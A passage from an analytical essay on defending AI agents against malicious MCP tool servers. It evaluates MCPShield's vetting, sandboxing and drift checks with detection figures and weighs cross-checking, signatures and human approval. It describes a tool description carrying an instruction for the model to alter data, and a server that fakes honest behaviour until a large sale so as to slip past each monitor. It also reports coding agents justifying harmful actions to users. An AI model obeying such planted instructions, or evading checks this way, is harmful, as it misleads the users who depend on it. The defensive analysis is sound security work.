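Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield reads the tools' descriptions and makes trial calls with invented inputs, by default four per tool. The model checks whether each result is malicious or inconsistent with the tool's description. If more than half of the trial calls fail, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise, the model makes a final decision based on all the results and descriptions together.

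During use, the server runs in a restricted environment where MCPShield blocks access to all but approved files and internet addresses and records what the server does. The model then reviews the record for suspicious behaviour, such as reading a sensitive file that the task doesn't require.

After the first five calls, MCPShield compares the server's recent and earlier behaviour at every third call. The model scores the change from 1 to 5, and a high score leads to rejection. Under its instructions, a change alone is not malicious, since honest servers also add tools and move to new addresses.

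The table shows the share of malicious servers that each model stopped in the result-manipulation suite (MCP-Artifact) and in 16 cases where a server turned malicious after a period of normal use. Without MCPShield, no model stopped any of those 16. The last column shows how often MCPShield rejected honest servers.

| Model | MCP-Artifact, no defence | MCP-Artifact, MCPShield | Turned malicious later, MCPShield | Honest servers rejected |
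|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 90% | 91.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 100% | 95.5% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 100% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40% | 100% | 97.5% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 30% | 95% | 83.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30% | 100% | 92.2% | 29.4% |

Across all six test suites, with 76 malicious servers, the average rose from 10% to 95%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MCPShield achieves this without excessive rejection. That is fair for the first three models but hard to accept for Qwen. Suppose a company vets 1,000 servers, ten of them malicious. At the rates in the table, Qwen would reject all ten and about 291 benign servers, so only about 3% of the rejected servers would be malicious. GPT-4o mini would miss one malicious server and reject about 23 benign ones.

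The initial vetting uses roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary request to the server. In most of the test suites, a request used about 230 to 750 tokens, so vetting one server would use from a few thousand to tens of thousands. That overhead is modest if the agent will use the server every day, but high if it needs the server only once. The later comparisons add an average of 29% to 78% to the server's normal token use, depending on the model.

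### A server that behaves well until the agent trusts it

The high detection rates are less reassuring for false data. The sample server from MCP-Artifact that Zhou and colleagues describe is a weather server whose description includes an instruction for the model to shift the temperature. MCPShield checks particularly for instructions in descriptions when it makes its final decision before use, so it may have detected the instruction rather than the wrong temperature.

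The price server from the beginning of this section is a harder test. Its description is accurate and contains no instructions, and it quotes true prices until a large sale, so it passes the trial calls. Those calls also carry a marker that identifies them as trials, which makes them a poor test of a server designed to deceive.

When the large sale comes, the server returns a price that is 10% too low. It opens no extra files and contacts no new addresses, so the restricted environment has nothing to block or report. The later comparison might register the lower price as a change, but prices do change, and the number fits the tool's description, so MCPShield would probably let it through. If the server had quoted low prices from the first call, the comparison would find no change.

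The 16 cases of servers that turned malicious don't contradict this. The sample server switched to malicious weather tools between the fifth and fifteenth call. These tools apparently came from another suite, where they also altered files and contacted outside addresses. For five of the six models, the stage that monitors such actions caught more of the 16 cases than either other stage. The comparison over time, which was designed to catch servers that turn malicious, accounted for between 1% and 27%.

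MCPShield also depends on observing the server. Zhou and colleagues tested servers that users run themselves. If the operator runs the server elsewhere, the agent sees only the results, and the researchers acknowledge that such cases need other protection.

Other forms of vetting have the same gap. For *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries and scanned those from four. They found 833 with exploitable flaws in their code and 18 with suspicious descriptions. They also found that weak ownership checks could let an attacker take over a server that people already trust. Their scanner can warn about flawed code and misleading descriptions before installation, but a server can change hands afterwards, and one with well-written code can still return false results.

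### Second providers, signatures and human approval

The most direct defence is to check the price with a second provider. With three providers, the agent can use the middle price. If only one provider returns a false price, the middle price is still within the range of the other two providers' prices.

Comparing results from several providers works only if the providers are independent. Two servers with different names may buy their data from the same company or belong to the same operator. Prices from honest providers also differ slightly, so the agent has to tolerate some disagreement. If it accepts differences of up to 1%, a false price just inside that limit could cost almost $10,000 on a sale worth $1 million. Some information, such as a company's bank balance, has only one source.

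If an exchange digitally signs its prices, the agent can detect whether a server in between has altered them. Song and colleagues recommend signing tool descriptions and code as well, so that nobody can secretly replace them after a user has approved them. But a signature proves only who issued the data and that it hasn't changed since it was signed. An exchange can sign a false price, and a server can pass on an old signed price unless the signature covers the time and the agent checks it. Signatures on individual news reports also wouldn't reveal that the server had left out the unfavourable ones.

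Many applications ask the user to approve each tool call, but people stop paying attention when there are too many requests. In Song and colleagues' study, nine of the 20 participants admitted that they no longer read warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five approved everything automatically out of habit. Asking only about costly actions, such as large payments, would leave users fewer requests to read.

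Even an attentive user can't catch a false price if the approval message repeats it. Choi and colleagues found that coding agents justified harmful actions with their own mistaken reading of the data, which made the actions look safe to the user. A user would probably approve a message like "Sell ten units at $2,700, the current market price?" The message would be much more useful if the application added a price from a second provider, obtained without going through the agent or the first server. The user would then see the second provider's price of $3,000 next to the $2,700 before the sale.
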